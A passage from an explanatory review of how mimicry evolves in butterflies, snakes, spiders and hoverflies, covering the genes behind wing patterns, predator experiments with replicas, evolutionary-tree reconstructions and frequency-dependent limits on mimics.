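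According to *Synteny-Based Genome Assembly for 16 Species of Heliconius Butterflies*, *Heliconius numata* most likely acquired the first inversion by interbreeding with another species, *Heliconius pardalinus*. A species can therefore gain a large block of pattern genes all at once, even if that block took a long time to evolve elsewhere.

The forms also seem to have become more distinct after they arose. A butterfly that inherits two different versions of *P* could have a muddled pattern that predators don't recognise. Le Poul, Whibley and colleagues measured the whole wing pattern in controlled crosses in *Evolution of dominance mechanisms at a butterfly mimicry supergene* (2014). When both versions came from the same area, one was strictly dominant, and the offspring looked like good mimics. When they came from distant populations, dominance varied from one part of the wing to another.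 Selection has apparently favoured strict dominance in the combinations that occur in nature, so *P*'s ability to switch cleanly between forms probably evolved partly after the forms themselves.

### The same two genes across 120 million years

In the broadest study so far, *Genetic parallelism underpins convergent mimicry coloration in Lepidoptera across 120 million years* (April 2026), Ben Chehida, van der Heijden and colleagues examined seven butterfly species and a day-flying moth from the "tiger" group of Central and South American mimics. More than 100 species share these orange, black and yellow patterns, and many of them taste foul. Several of the butterfly species have different versions of the pattern in different regions, so the team could look for the genes that distinguish them.

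To study the yellow forewing band, the team sequenced 285 wild butterflies from four species in three genera. In all four, the variants that best matched the band lay in the same part of *ivory*, although some of these lineages separated about 28 million years ago. In three of the species, the perfectly matching stretch was only about 1,200 to 2,100 bases long. The DNA in these stretches did not resemble that of the other species, so the band probably came from separate mutations in each.

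In most cases, the strongest associations with black or orange hindwings were near *optix*. Crosses of *Heliconius pardalinus* also pointed to *ivory* and *optix*. The team then disabled each gene in *Mechanitis messenoides*, one of the four yellow-banded species. Without *ivory*, black and orange scales turned yellow, and without *optix*, orange scales turned black. In pupae that would develop a yellow band, *ivory* was inactive exactly where the band would form.

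The moth, *Chetone histrio*, has two forms that fly together in Peru. The team found that the forms differ by an inversion of about a million bases, which contains *ivory*. One end is almost at the same place as an end of the first *Heliconius numata* inversion, and the other is within eight genes of that inversion's other end. The moth's lineage separated from that of the butterflies about 120 million years ago, so the two inversions presumably arose independently.

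Ben Chehida and colleagues think this helps settle the old dispute. They expected from Fisher's account that modifiers would be scattered across the genome, but they found them beside the switches. In *Mechanitis messenoides*, for example, three adjacent regions near *optix* were associated with black on the hindwing, the forewing base and the forewing tip. The researchers conclude that evolution towards these patterns tends to happen in a few large steps.

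Their evidence that a few genes are used again and again is very strong. The case against scattered modifiers is weaker, for several reasons:

- The method compares butterflies within a species, so it can't detect a modifier that all of them carry. If Fisher and Charlesworth are right, many refinements may be of this kind.
- The yellow-band samples ranged from 49 to 111 butterflies per species, which is enough to find a switch but could easily miss genes with small effects. The team mostly scored features as present or absent, and the 2013 study found its scattered modifiers by measuring them. (They did measure hindwing black in *Mechanitis messenoides*, with much the same result.)
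- The forms being compared already have warning patterns that other species share. The genes that move a species from one such pattern to another need not be the ones that first gave it a warning pattern.

The tiger group is also mostly Müllerian, but the same genes have also been linked to mimicry in harmless species. *Optix and cortex/ivory/mir-193 again* reports that, among 645 *Hypolimnas* butterflies, differences between Batesian forms were associated with DNA near *optix* and *ivory*.

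### Does a large-effect locus mean a large first step?

A gene with a large effect did not necessarily gain that effect in a single mutation. Fisher's modifiers could have enlarged the effect of a switch, and many small mutations in the switch gene can also add up to a large difference. If ten mutations in the regulatory elements of *ivory* each widened a pale band slightly, a cross between the oldest and newest forms would show one gene with a large effect.

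Breeding more butterflies would hardly help separate the mutations. The 2013 study assumed a recombination rate of about 1% per 276,000 bases. At that rate, two mutations 1,500 bases apart would separate in roughly one offspring in 18,000.

The mimetic version of *doublesex* is the best evidence that this kind of accumulation happens. It has at least four new elements that the present pattern requires, and one mutation probably couldn't have produced them all. However, this doesn't show that the pattern evolved gradually. The first element may have produced a rough mimic by itself, and the gene may have come to depend on the others later. Deleting an element from the present version shows whether the butterfly needs it now, but the result may not look like any ancestor.

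Counting DNA differences is also a poor way to tell how mimicry evolved. *Tracing the origin and evolution of supergene mimicry in butterflies* (Zhang, Westerman and colleagues, 2017) compared 61 genomes from *Papilio polytes* and its closest relatives. The mimetic versions of *doublesex* all descend from one ancestral version and differ from the non-mimetic ones at a great many positions. In the paper's simulations, most of these differences became common only because they happened to be on the chromosome where mimicry arose. The family tree of the *doublesex* versions does show that the mimetic version kept changing after it appeared, since one dark form seems to have evolved twice from another mimetic form.

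A more direct test would be to rebuild the early stages by adding the new elements to the non-mimetic version of *doublesex* one at a time. If the first element alone produces a recognisable likeness, the two-step hypothesis gains support. If it changes the wings only slightly, and each later element adds a little more, then the large-effect locus grew from small steps. To add the elements in the order they evolved, researchers would need a relative with only some of the six. The mimetic versions found so far in *Papilio polytes* and *Papilio alphenor* have all six.

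Researchers would also need to control for modifiers elsewhere in the genome. The hooded-rat experiment that Fisher cited suggests they could do this by breeding the mimetic allele into a population that has never had mimics and seeing how much of the likeness survives. Any likeness that disappears probably depended on other genes. Crosses between distant populations of *Heliconius numata* are a partial test of this kind, and the clean dominance did break down in them.

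Even a complete reconstruction would show only how much the wing changed at each step. Whether a change was large in Turner's sense depends on how predators respond to the new form.

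## Experiments with predators on crude and intermediate mimics

Most of the intermediate forms in a mimic's evolution no longer exist, but experimenters can make clay, paper or plastic versions of what they might have looked like and offer these to real predators. This lets them check whether the fitness valley exists outside mathematical models. It can also help explain why so many living mimics are still crude if resemblance protects them.

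### Snakes between camouflage and mimicry

Kikuchi and Pfennig's clay-snake experiment comes closest to the original problem because one of its replicas was camouflaged. In the southeastern United States, the harmless scarlet kingsnake has red, yellow and black rings like those of the venomous eastern coral snake. To check that the kingsnake had a drab ancestor, Kikuchi and Pfennig scored the colours and patterns of 31 related species and mapped the scores onto a family tree. The ancestor probably had dark blotches on a lighter background, much like the living eastern milksnake.

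They then made clay replicas of the milksnake pattern, the kingsnake pattern and a pattern halfway between them on 12 measurements. They set out 780 replicas in groups of three, one of each pattern, at 13 sites in Florida and 13 in southern North Carolina. The ratio of coral snakes to kingsnakes is about six times as high in Florida as in North Carolina. After 30 to 36 days, the researchers checked the replicas for tooth and beak marks.

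Predators attacked 104 of the 748 usable replicas, 55 in Florida and 49 in North Carolina. In North Carolina they attacked the intermediate pattern more than the other two (p = 0.05), while in Florida attack rates barely differed among the three (p > 0.9). Kikuchi and Pfennig conclude that mimicry doesn't always need a large first mutation, though they say one could still have occurred in these snakes.

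The contrast between the two states is weaker than it looks. By a rough calculation, the Florida result is compatible with predators attacking the intermediate replicas 50% more often than the others. Kikuchi and Pfennig also tested each state separately. If the two estimates are about equally precise, the difference between the states falls well short of statistical significance. The experiment suggests that coral snakes can fill in the valley where they are common, but establishing this would take more replicas.

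Most of the attackers were mammals, such as black bears and opossums, which probably see fewer colours than birds do, so the result may not carry over to insects hunted by birds. Kingsnakes also already lived in both areas. Predators that had eaten some of them may have been more willing to attack anything with rings, so the valley could have been shallower when mimicry first evolved.

### Butterflies between two warning patterns

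The evidence for a valley between two established warning patterns is stronger. In Panama, two *Heliconius* species with different patterns occasionally interbreed, and their hybrids match neither pattern. Merrill, Wallbank and colleagues (2012), in *Disruptive ecological selection on a mating cue*, put out 1,440 artificial butterflies with colours adjusted for bird vision. They counted attacks on 30 of the 460 hybrids they recovered (6.5%), compared with 28 of the 926 butterflies with a parental pattern (3.0%). They inferred half of these attacks from missing bodies, which something other than a bird might have taken. But hybrids still had a higher attack rate when the researchers counted only beak marks.

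Merrill and colleagues also released live butterflies into cages with wild-caught birds. Hybrids lasted 57 minutes on average before an attack, compared with 80 for one parent species, *Heliconius melpomene*, and 65 for the other, *Heliconius cydno*. The difference between the hybrids and *Heliconius cydno* was not significant. Nearly all the birds that attacked came from the forest edge, where *Heliconius cydno* is less common, so many of them may never have learned its pattern.

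In their Peruvian experiment, Arias and colleagues included paper copies of an edible, camouflaged butterfly. Predators attacked these about as rarely as the familiar warning patterns, and less often than the in-between forms. The in-between forms lay between two warning patterns, not between a warning pattern and camouflage. They did better when the two local patterns were similar, which the simple bell-curve calculation also predicts, since the valley becomes shallower as the peaks move closer together.

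### Printed insects from fly to wasp

Clay and paper replicas leave out a lot of detail. Christopher Taylor and colleagues made more realistic replicas for *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* (2025). They photographed flies and wasps from 36 angles, built three-dimensional images, and gradually changed the shape, colour, pattern and size of one insect into those of another. They printed the results in coloured plastic. To the human eye, some of the printed mimics look more like a common wasp than any living hoverfly does.

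The predators were wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge, England. The birds had learned to flip the lids off small dishes to find mealworms. For three weeks, the researchers fixed a printed fly to the lid of each dish that held a mealworm and a printed wasp to the lid of each empty one. On the first day, the birds showed no preference. By the end, 88% of the first 15 dishes they opened at a feeder had flies on them.

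Taylor and colleagues then introduced insects from three gradients, each ending at the common wasp. One began with a fly that doesn't mimic wasps, another with a moderately good hoverfly mimic and the third with a very good one. Each feeder had 49 dishes: 17 with wasps and no food, 10 with the familiar fly, and two for each of 11 new forms, all of which came with a mealworm. Because birds should open the most promising dishes first, the researchers measured protection by how late in the sequence the birds opened a dish.

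The birds began with the least wasp-like insects, and their choices became more accurate over about ten days. After that, protection generally rose with resemblance to the wasp. Forms that were 75% wasp did better than those that were 50% wasp or less, but the birds still chose them earlier than they chose the wasps. These results came from 3,071 dish presentations at three feeders, which at least ten birds visited regularly.

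In a separate test, the researchers replaced half of the printed insects with real, dead ones. The birds opened dishes with printed flies before those with real flies, and avoided real and printed wasps equally. They could evidently tell some prints from real insects, but they applied what they had learned to both.

The conditions made discrimination easy, because the insects kept still and the birds could compare them side by side and had weeks to practise. The experiment shows how finely great tits can discriminate, but they may usually do so less finely when an insect flies past.

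Protection rose from the fly end of the gradient without an initial dip. This is better evidence about mimics whose ancestors were already conspicuous and good to eat than about mimics with camouflaged ancestors, which may still have faced a valley. The starting fly sat in full view on a lid, and the birds had learned that it meant food, so it had no protection to lose and any resemblance to a wasp could only help. To measure how much protection a drab fly would lose as it became less camouflaged, researchers would have to hide the printed insects against natural backgrounds and make the birds search for them.

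### Which features birds use

The great tits saw insects that differed from one another in every feature at once. To separate the effects of these features, Taylor and colleagues trained domestic chicks to expect a mealworm under a fly and nothing under a wasp. They then showed the chicks insects with 31 combinations of fly-like, intermediate and wasp-like shape, colour, pattern and size.

The chicks opened every dish, so the researchers measured how long they hesitated, typically 0.86 seconds for a fly and 1.28 seconds for a wasp. Wasp-like colour made them hesitate longer, and all five of the best-fitting statistical models included this effect. Size also seemed to matter, although the fly and the wasp differed by only 2 millimetres in length. Pattern and shape had weaker effects. The difference of about 0.4 seconds between fly and wasp is small, but it could be enough for a live insect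 to escape.

Kazemi, Gamberale-Stille and colleagues had found a stronger effect of colour in *Stimulus salience as an explanation for imperfect mimicry* (2014). Salience means how prominent a feature is to the animal. The researchers gave blue tits artificial prey that differed in colour, pattern and shape. The birds avoided mimics that shared only the model species' colour about as much as they avoided perfect mimics. Mimics that shared only the model's pattern or shape gained no protection. The birds could learn to use any of the three features, but they learned colour faster, and it overshadowed the other two.

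Feature-saltation theory predicted this result. The result also supports the theory's explanation of crude mimics, since selection would do little to improve the overshadowed features.

The same line of research led to an attempt to reconstruct the first step in a real species. The black swallowtail, a North American butterfly, mimics the dark, foul-tasting pipevine swallowtail, and biologists have long supposed that its ancestor looked more like the yellow *Papilio machaon*. In *Learning of salient prey traits explains Batesian mimicry evolution* (2018), researchers crossed the black swallowtail with *Papilio machaon* and used the hybrids' darkened wings to approximate the first mutant. They tested three predictions on wild birds:

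- The change from yellow to dark should be highly salient, so that birds readily distinguish the first mutant from its ancestors.
- The remaining difference between the mutant and the model species should be moderately salient, so that selection can still improve the likeness.
- The difference between today's mimic and the model species should have very low salience, so that improvement levels off.

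The results supported all three, which fits the two-step hypothesis well. But a hybrid is only a stand-in, because it differs from *Papilio machaon* in many genes, not just one. The tests of salience also do not show how much protection, if any, the ancestor would have lost by turning dark.

### Why crude mimics persist

In *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013) reviewed 11 explanations of imperfect mimicry. In some, people misjudge the resemblance, or the mimic has not yet been able to improve. In others, selection for improvement is weak, or a crude mimic has some advantage over an accurate one. Several explanations could apply to the same species.

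People may notice flaws that predators ignore. Coral snakes and scarlet kingsnakes have coloured rings in different orders, with black separating red from yellow in the kingsnake. Predators probably pay little attention to the order, although the proportions of red and black do seem to matter.

In a 1993 experiment that Kikuchi and Pfennig describe, pigeons trained on pictures of wasps and hoverflies responded to a 50% match as they did to a perfect one. But the pictures reproduced colours for human eyes, so they may have left out differences that birds can see. Later work found that people and pigeons rank hoverflies in much the same way, and the great tits in the printing experiment could tell 75% wasp-like forms from wasps. At least some hoverflies that look crude to people must therefore look crude to birds too.

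**Harmful errors and relaxed selection.** A bird may be able to see a difference between a harmless fly and the stinging insect it mimics, and still avoid attacking because the risk is too high. Suppose a fly provides one unit of food and a sting does as much harm as losing four. Attacking insects with a given appearance benefits the bird, on average, only if more than 80% of them are flies. If a sting is as bad as losing 19 units, more than 95% must be flies. If 90% of the insects that look like a crude mimic are flies, attacking them is therefore worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

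Once birds avoid such an insect, a closer resemblance helps it little, so selection for accuracy weakens. More wasps have the same effect as worse stings, and a similar effect of abundance could explain why intermediate snakes did no worse than the others in Florida. Chittka and Osorio (2007), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry?*, suggest that the way predators learn and decide could fully protect some partial mimics, even though predators can tell them from the model species.

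In *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, Pike and Burman (2023) used people as predators to test the effect of the penalty for attacking a harmful model species. Participants had to separate artificial mimics from artificial examples of the model. Some received a mild electric shock when they attacked a harmful one, and others felt only a vibration. The results were consistent with harsher penalties giving crude mimics more protection.

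The great tits, by contrast, lost only a little time when they opened an empty dish, so they had little reason to avoid insects they were unsure about. Their fine discrimination is therefore compatible with relaxed selection, but it weakens the version of the argument in which birds spare crude mimics because they can't see the difference.

Evidence on whether the food value of prey affects mimicry is mixed. Kikuchi and Pfennig report that larger hoverflies tend to be better mimics, perhaps because birds gain more by attacking them. But Wheelwright (2020), in *Factors affecting the evolution of mimicry*, compared museum specimens of mimics and their model species as a bird might see them and found no significant effect of size. Two experiments in the same thesis also gave no direct evidence that the nutritional value of prey affects how carefully chicks discriminate.

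A mimic halfway between two model species of wasp might gain some protection from its resemblance to each. Taylor and colleagues tested this with a gradient of forms that ran from the common wasp to a solitary wasp and extended beyond both. One form halfway between the wasps was no closer to the common wasp than a form beyond the common wasp's end of the gradient, but it was much closer to the solitary wasp. If the protection from resembling each wasp adds up, the halfway form should be safer.

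Across 5,987 dish presentations, mostly to great tits, a form's protection depended on how closely it resembled the most similar wasp that the birds had learned to avoid. Forms intermediate between the two wasps got no extra protection, whether the birds had learned to avoid one wasp or both.

The birds also discriminated less sharply than in the earlier experiment, possibly because telling so many wasp-like forms apart was less worth the effort. A second model species could therefore weaken selection for accurate mimicry even without favouring intermediate mimics, and it gives mimics another pattern to evolve towards. However, all the birds came from one population, so an intermediate mimic might still do well where different predators have learned to avoid different wasps.

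An insect that looks crude to a bird may look accurate to a mantis. Taylor and colleagues prodded praying mantises, jumping spiders and crab spiders with a wasp replica to make wasps unpleasant, then showed them the gradient from the ordinary fly to the common wasp. Mantises hesitated about as long before striking a half-wasp as before striking a full one. Jumping spiders reached a similar level of caution only with the 75% wasp. Crab spiders responded less clearly but seemed to treat the half-wasp much like a wasp.

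The samples were small, with only eight mantises, and the comparison with birds isn't entirely fair because the researchers punished the mantises and spiders for wasps but only withheld food from the birds. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the invertebrates' caution rather than poorer discrimination. But the three kinds of invertebrate differed from each other even though they received the same sort of punishment. A crude mimic could therefore do well where mantises are its main predators, even if great tits would select for a better one.

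Accurate mimicry may also have disadvantages. In some ant-mimicking spiders, a closer resemblance to ants may make it harder to escape predators that hunt ants. Males of two *Heliconius* species that share a warning pattern spend a lot of time courting each other's females, so a less exact match might help them find mates of their own species.

Another proposal is that a mixture of wasp and fly features confuses predators for long enough to let the insect escape. If so, some intermediate forms should be safer than more accurate ones, but Taylor and colleagues found no such advantage. They measured only how predators responded to motionless or mechanically moved plastic insects, so they could not have detected whether mimicry hinders a live insect's courtship or slows its running.

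## Evolutionary trees of mimics

Experiments with replicas can show how an intermediate form fares among today's predators, but not whether a mimic's ancestors ever looked like it. Biologists investigate that by working backwards from living species. Kikuchi and Pfennig did this on a small scale when they inferred that the scarlet kingsnake had a blotched ancestor. Larger studies try to work out the order in which the parts of a mimic's resemblance appeared.

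### Inferring ancestors from living species

Researchers compare the same stretches of DNA across many species to work out how the species are related. Fossils of known age help date some of the branching points. They then record a trait in each living species and infer what the ancestors were like. If every spider in a group has thin legs, but only one branch within the group has a narrow waist, thin legs probably came first.

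The simplest method, parsimony, chooses the history with the fewest changes. It ignores time, so it treats a change as equally likely on a short branch and a long one. Other methods use a mathematical model of how traits change. For a measured trait such as body length, the basic model is a random walk, and the estimate for an ancestor is an average of its living relatives' values, weighted toward the closer relatives.

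This averaging can hide a leap. Suppose two sister species separated 5 million years ago, and a third species separated from both 10 million years ago. On a scale of resemblance to an ant, the first sister scores 0.4 and the other two species score 0.1. Suppose the sisters' ancestor also scored 0.1, and the first sister reached 0.4 in a single mutation. The random-walk estimate for the ancestor is about 0.23, which implies an intermediate form that never existed.

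A method that assumes a constant rate of evolution will underestimate the change on a branch where evolution sped up (Joy, Liang and colleagues, 2016, *Ancestral Reconstruction*). Even if researchers knew exactly what the species at both ends of a branch looked like, they couldn't tell one leap from many small steps without a fossil or a living species that split off partway along.

Joy and colleagues describe a test of parsimony methods on a virus whose history was known because researchers had bred its lineages in the laboratory. The clear spots that the virus makes in a layer of bacteria had tended to shrink over time. Applied to the final viruses, the methods got the ancestral spot size wrong. Correcting the error required samples from earlier in the experiment, the equivalent of fossils.

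Some newer models allow for sudden jumps. *Trophic niche shifts and phenotypic trait evolution are largely decoupled*, a study of Australasian parrots, reports that such a model fitted three of four traits well. In *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts*, Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2026) used a sample of more than 21,000 vertebrate species to infer rare, large shifts in favoured body size. But these models can infer jumps that never happened. *Evolutionary jumps in bacterial GC content* notes that this may happen if the tree leaves out close relatives or makes a branch too short.

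### Spiders that look like ants

Many predators avoid ants, which can be aggressive or taste bad, and spiders in at least 16 families have evolved to resemble them. This requires large changes to the spider's body. A typical spider is stocky, with two body parts and eight legs, while an accurate mimic is thin and appears to have three body parts, six legs and two antennae.

Kelly, Derkarabetian and colleagues (2025), in *Batesian Mimicry Converges toward Inaccuracy in Myrmecomorphic Spiders*, studied two groups that evolved this resemblance independently, one of jumping spiders and one of sac spiders. They scored nine traits:

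- how thin the legs are;
- how elongated the front body part, the abdomen and the stalk between them are (three traits);
- how far the front body part and the abdomen narrow at a "waist", seen from above and from the side (four traits); and
- whether pale bands or dark patches create the illusion of an ant's body or eyes.

The overall score is the average of the nine. Even an ordinary spider scores above zero because its legs are longer than they are wide, so Kelly and colleagues counted a spider as a mimic only if it scored at least 0.15, and as an accurate mimic if it scored at least 0.30.

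| | Jumping spiders | Sac spiders |
|---|---|---|
| Specimens | 204 | 91 |
| Non-mimics (below 0.15) | 0 | 21 |
| Inaccurate mimics (0.15 to below 0.30) | 77 | 69 |
| Accurate mimics (0.30 and above) | 127 | 1 |
| Average score | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Inferred optimum | 0.15–0.18 | 0.13–0.15 |

If mimicry becomes accurate gradually, the close relatives of accurate species should be moderately accurate, and those of moderately accurate species should be inaccurate. If it becomes accurate in one large step, the close relatives of accurate species should be non-mimics or poor mimics. Kelly and colleagues found the gradual pattern. In both groups, moderately accurate species descended from inaccurate ancestors, and in the jumping spiders, accurate species descended from moderately accurate ones.

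The traits also changed at different times. In the jumping spiders, the front body part was already elongated in the group's common ancestor and grew longer later. A waist on this part also appeared early, although some lineages lost it and a group in Madagascar then regained it. The waist on the abdomen was gained and lost much more often, perhaps because a narrow abdomen has less room for eggs.

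Accurate mimicry as a whole was just as unstable, and lineages gained and lost it several times. The best-fitting models combine the random walk with a pull towards a favoured score, which Kelly and colleagues call the optimum. This optimum was low in both groups. They conclude that biologists should explain how a few mimics remain accurate instead of asking why so many are inaccurate.

The evidence for a gradual build-up is more convincing than the evidence for the optimum. Nobody measured how well spiders with different scores survive, so the optimum is only the value that best fits the spread of scores across the tree. It lies at or below the study's threshold for mimicry for the sac spiders, and at about half the average score for the jumping spiders, none of which scored below 0.16. The tree included 16 jumping spiders from outside the group, which may have lowered the estimate if the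 calculation used them.

How mimicry began is a separate question from how it improved. The two-step hypothesis also predicts inaccurate ancestors with more accurate descendants, because its first mutation produces only a rough likeness. All the jumping spiders in the mimetic group were mimics, so their first step probably lies on the single branch leading to the whole group, where a tree provides the least information. The main models that Kelly and colleagues compared also didn't allow for sudden jumps. The sac spiders are better evidence of how mimicry began, because their scores run from 0.10 upwards and many species score just above the threshold.

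The only accurate mimic among the sac spiders, *Myrmecium bifasciatum*, could be an exception. Its closest relative on the tree is a poor mimic, and long branches separate the two. Kelly and colleagues think intermediate species probably existed and are missing from their sample, but they accept that a sudden change is possible.

### Butterflies that look like leaves

When a *Kallima* butterfly closes its wings, it looks like a dead leaf, with a dark midrib running across both wings and fainter veins on either side. Biologists call resemblance to an inedible object masquerade. Hoverflies, by contrast, deter birds by looking like dangerous insects. *Kallima*'s disguise doesn't depend on birds learning to avoid a harmful species, because they mistake the butterfly for a leaf rather than for another animal.

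*Kallima* has long been a test case for gradual evolution. Alfred Russel Wallace and Charles Darwin thought that natural selection produced the leaf pattern gradually. The zoologist St. George Mivart objected that a poor likeness to a leaf would not have protected the first butterflies that had it. In the twentieth century the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt argued that the pattern must have appeared suddenly, without intermediates.

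Suzuki, Tomita and Sezutsu (2014), in *Gradual and contingent evolutionary emergence of leaf mimicry in butterfly wing patterns*, compared *Kallima* with 45 related species. All of them have wing patterns made from the same set of bands, spots and eyespots. In *Kallima*, some of these have straightened and lined up to form the leaf "veins", and others have almost disappeared. The researchers scored 11 features as *Kallima*-like or not, and inferred their states in four successive ancestors.

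The oldest ancestor did not look like a leaf. By the second ancestor, a spot on the hindwing had faded and one hindwing band had straightened. By the third, a forewing band had become a single broken line, a second hindwing band had faded, and a third had split into pieces. The fourth had the full leaf pattern. This is good evidence against Goldschmidt's version, in which the whole pattern appears at once.

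It is weaker evidence that every step was small. At least five of the 11 features, including the loss of the eyespots on both wings, seem to have changed between the third ancestor and the fourth, and the reconstruction of the ancestors can't show whether they changed together. Suzuki and colleagues also looked for pairs of features in which one usually changed before the other. They found signs of such an order in 13 of the 55 pairs, but the evidence was strong in only four. Because they scored each feature as one of two states, a band that straightened over a million years would look the same in their data as one that straightened in a single mutation.

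Mivart's objection also remains partly unanswered, because Suzuki and colleagues could not say how the intermediate butterflies survived. They suggest that a bird searching a large area has little time to inspect each object, so even a poor leaf mimic may escape. If the ancestral butterfly was already camouflaged, Turner's argument about leaf-like green insects may also apply.

### Losing mimicry

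Mimicry can disappear completely, and seems to have done so many times in snakes. In *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*, Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016) combined an evolutionary tree of snakes with the ranges of more than 1,000 species. They inferred at least 19 separate origins of red and black bands in harmless snakes. Every origin they could date reliably came after coral snakes had reached the Americas.

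They also found many losses, scattered across the tree. The tropics, where coral snakes are most diverse, had 5.7 times as many losses as the northern temperate zone. Nobody knows why the tropics had more, when one might expect a mimic to lose its bands where coral snakes are absent. In a commentary on the study, Pfennig, who also worked on the clay snakes, points out that a species losing mimicry should face the same fitness valley as one gaining it.

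The study reveals little about how the snakes evolved mimicry, because it sorted them only into those with red and black coloration and those without. Its counts of how often mimicry evolved and was lost also depend on which species are in the tree. One group of snakes at first appeared to have evolved mimicry once, 25 million years ago, and never lost it. When Davis Rabosky and colleagues added the missing species, they found two more origins and three losses.

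Losses of mimicry seem to be rarer in butterflies. *The Diversity and Evolution of Batesian Mimicry in Papilio Swallowtail Butterflies* (Kunte, 2009) found no clear case of loss among the swallowtails. A better candidate was the North American admiral butterfly *Limenitis arthemis*. One subspecies in the eastern United States and another in the Southwest mimic the pipevine swallowtail. A third, further north, has white bands and isn't a mimic.

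In trees built from several genes, the southwestern mimic branches off first, so the eastern mimic and the white-banded form are each other's closest relatives. Either mimicry evolved once and the white-banded form lost it, or it evolved twice. Both histories require two changes, so neither is more parsimonious. Prudic and Oliver (2008) argued in *Once a Batesian mimic, not always a Batesian mimic* that the white-banded form lost mimicry in places where the pipevine swallowtail was absent.

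A rival analysis then grouped the two mimics together, which would mean that mimicry evolved once and was never lost. Oliver and Prudic (2010), in *Are mimics monophyletic?*, tested this grouping by simulating 15 possible histories and comparing them with data from eight genes. The data fitted only one history, in which the eastern mimic and the white-banded form were closest relatives. Fiedler (2010), in *The coming and going of Batesian mimicry in a Holarctic butterfly clade*, thought this might be one of the first known cases of mimicry evolving and then disappearing.

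Whole-genome data pointed to a different answer. Mullen, VanKuren and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Population History and Character Evolution among Hybridizing Lineages*, sequenced the genomes of 64 butterflies and found the same relationships as Oliver and Prudic. But when they built a tree from only the stretch of DNA next to *WntA* that is associated with the mimetic pattern, the two mimics grouped together. The mimics differ at about 1.5% of positions across the whole genome, but at only 0.8% in this stretch.

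The most likely explanation is interbreeding. Mullen and colleagues conclude that the mimetic version arose once, probably in the Southwest, and later passed into the eastern butterflies, whose ancestors had white bands. If so, the white-banded form never lost mimicry. The tree of the subspecies was right, but the trait's history did not follow it.

A gene's history can also differ from its species' history without interbreeding, if an ancestor carried several versions of the gene and its descendants kept different ones. Hibbins, Gibson and Hahn point out in *Determining the probability of hemiplasy in the presence of incomplete lineage sorting* that standard methods ignore such conflicts and can therefore get the number, timing and direction of changes wrong. Among closely related snakes, some of the inferred gains and losses could be errors of this kind. Interbreeding is a much less plausible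 explanation for similar bands in distantly related snakes.

### Body shape and wing colour

The spiders seem to have evolved their mimicry one body part at a time, whereas in some butterflies a single locus can switch the whole wing pattern. One of these butterflies, *Hypolimnas misippus*, appears to have recovered an old pattern this way. According to *Transposable Element Insertions Are Associated with Batesian Mimicry in the Pantropical Butterfly*, two large pieces of mobile DNA inserted at one locus probably disrupt a regulatory element and bring back a wing pattern found in related species. The restored pattern happens to resemble one form of a toxic butterfly. Turner had allowed for such a revival.

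The number of parts that must change together may explain the contrast. A wing pattern can change greatly when one gene becomes active in a different place, because the machinery for making coloured scales already exists. An ant-like spider needs thinner legs, a longer body and one or more waists, and a single mutation is unlikely to produce all of these in the right proportions. If each part helps a little alone, selection can add them one by one. The leaf butterflies fit this idea fairly well, since their resemblance to a leaf is only a wing pattern but has many parts and seems to have evolved in stages.

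This is an inference from a handful of cases, and no study here tested it directly. The deciding factor may be how many parts develop independently, since the gene *doublesex* changes both the hindwings and the abdomen of *Papilio memnon*. The two kinds of evidence also differ in what they can detect. Crosses and genome scans mostly compare forms within a species and easily find large switches, while trees compare species that separated millions of years ago and tend to make large changes look gradual. A fairer comparison would use the same method on both kinds of mimic, for example by crossing accurate and inaccurate ant-mimicking spiders, if any will interbreed, and counting the genes behind each trait.

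## Field studies of how common deceivers can become

Frequency-dependent selection should limit how common deceivers can become, because each additional mimic makes the signal it copies less reliable. This applies whether the resemblance arose in one large step or many small ones. Field studies confirm the limit but also show that some deceivers get around it.

### The receiver's threshold

Suppose a share p of the insects with a certain appearance are harmless. A bird that attacks one has a probability p of gaining a meal worth v, and a probability 1 − p of making an error that costs c. Attacking pays on average when

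p × v > (1 − p) × c

or, rearranged, when p > c / (v + c). With a meal worth 1 and a sting costing 4, this gives the 80% threshold of the earlier example. Put another way, the bird should stay away as long as there are fewer than c/v harmless insects for each harmful one, so a costlier error permits more deceivers.

Real predators differ in how hungry they are and what else they can eat, so protection should fade gradually rather than vanish at one value of p. Mimics may also stop spreading before they reach the threshold if bright colours have other disadvantages.

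The calculation assumes that the bird can tell whether an insect is harmless only by attacking it. Suppose instead that it can inspect the insect first, at a loss of k. Inspecting is better than staying away when p × v is greater than k. If k is 0.1, this is true once more than 10% of the insects are harmless, far below the 80% at which attacking without inspecting becomes better than staying away. If k is above 0.8, inspecting is never the best choice.

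Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, make a similar argument about signals in general. Receivers spend time and energy on checking a signal, and sometimes risk injury. When the information isn't worth that effort and risk, they do better to accept a less reliable signal that is easier to assess. This lets cheats persist, but checking becomes more worthwhile as cheats become more common, so Dawkins and Guilford expect cheats to stay rare.

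### Snake replicas inside and outside the coral snake's range

Where the model species is absent, every lookalike is harmless, so mimicry should give no protection, however dangerous the model species is. In 2001, David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig tested this prediction with replicas of two harmless coral-snake mimics, the scarlet kingsnake and the Sonoran mountain kingsnake of Arizona. Both mimics also live outside the range of their model species.

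UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) describes an experiment with about 1,200 plasticine replicas at 40 sites. Coral snakes lived at 14 of the 24 sites in Arizona and 8 of the 16 in the Carolinas. The researchers set the replicas out in threes: one with the kingsnake's rings, one with the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and one plain brown. They used the striped replica to check whether predators simply avoid bright colours. Karin Pfennig later scored the tooth marks without knowing where each replica had been, according to Endeavors, a magazine of the University of North Carolina.

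If predators ignored the rings, a third of their attacks would fall on ringed replicas. In Arizona, the share was about 13% where coral snakes lived and about 50% where they didn't. Published figures differ for the Carolinas. Wong's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics* quotes David Pfennig's figures of about 6% inside the coral snakes' range and 50% outside it, while Endeavors reports 65% outside. Either way, ringed replicas outside the range received more than a third of the attacks, perhaps because they were easier to see.

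Attacks on ringed replicas also rose gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, where coral snakes become scarcer. This is better evidence of frequency dependence than a comparison of areas with and without coral snakes, because it suggests that protection weakens before the snakes disappear.

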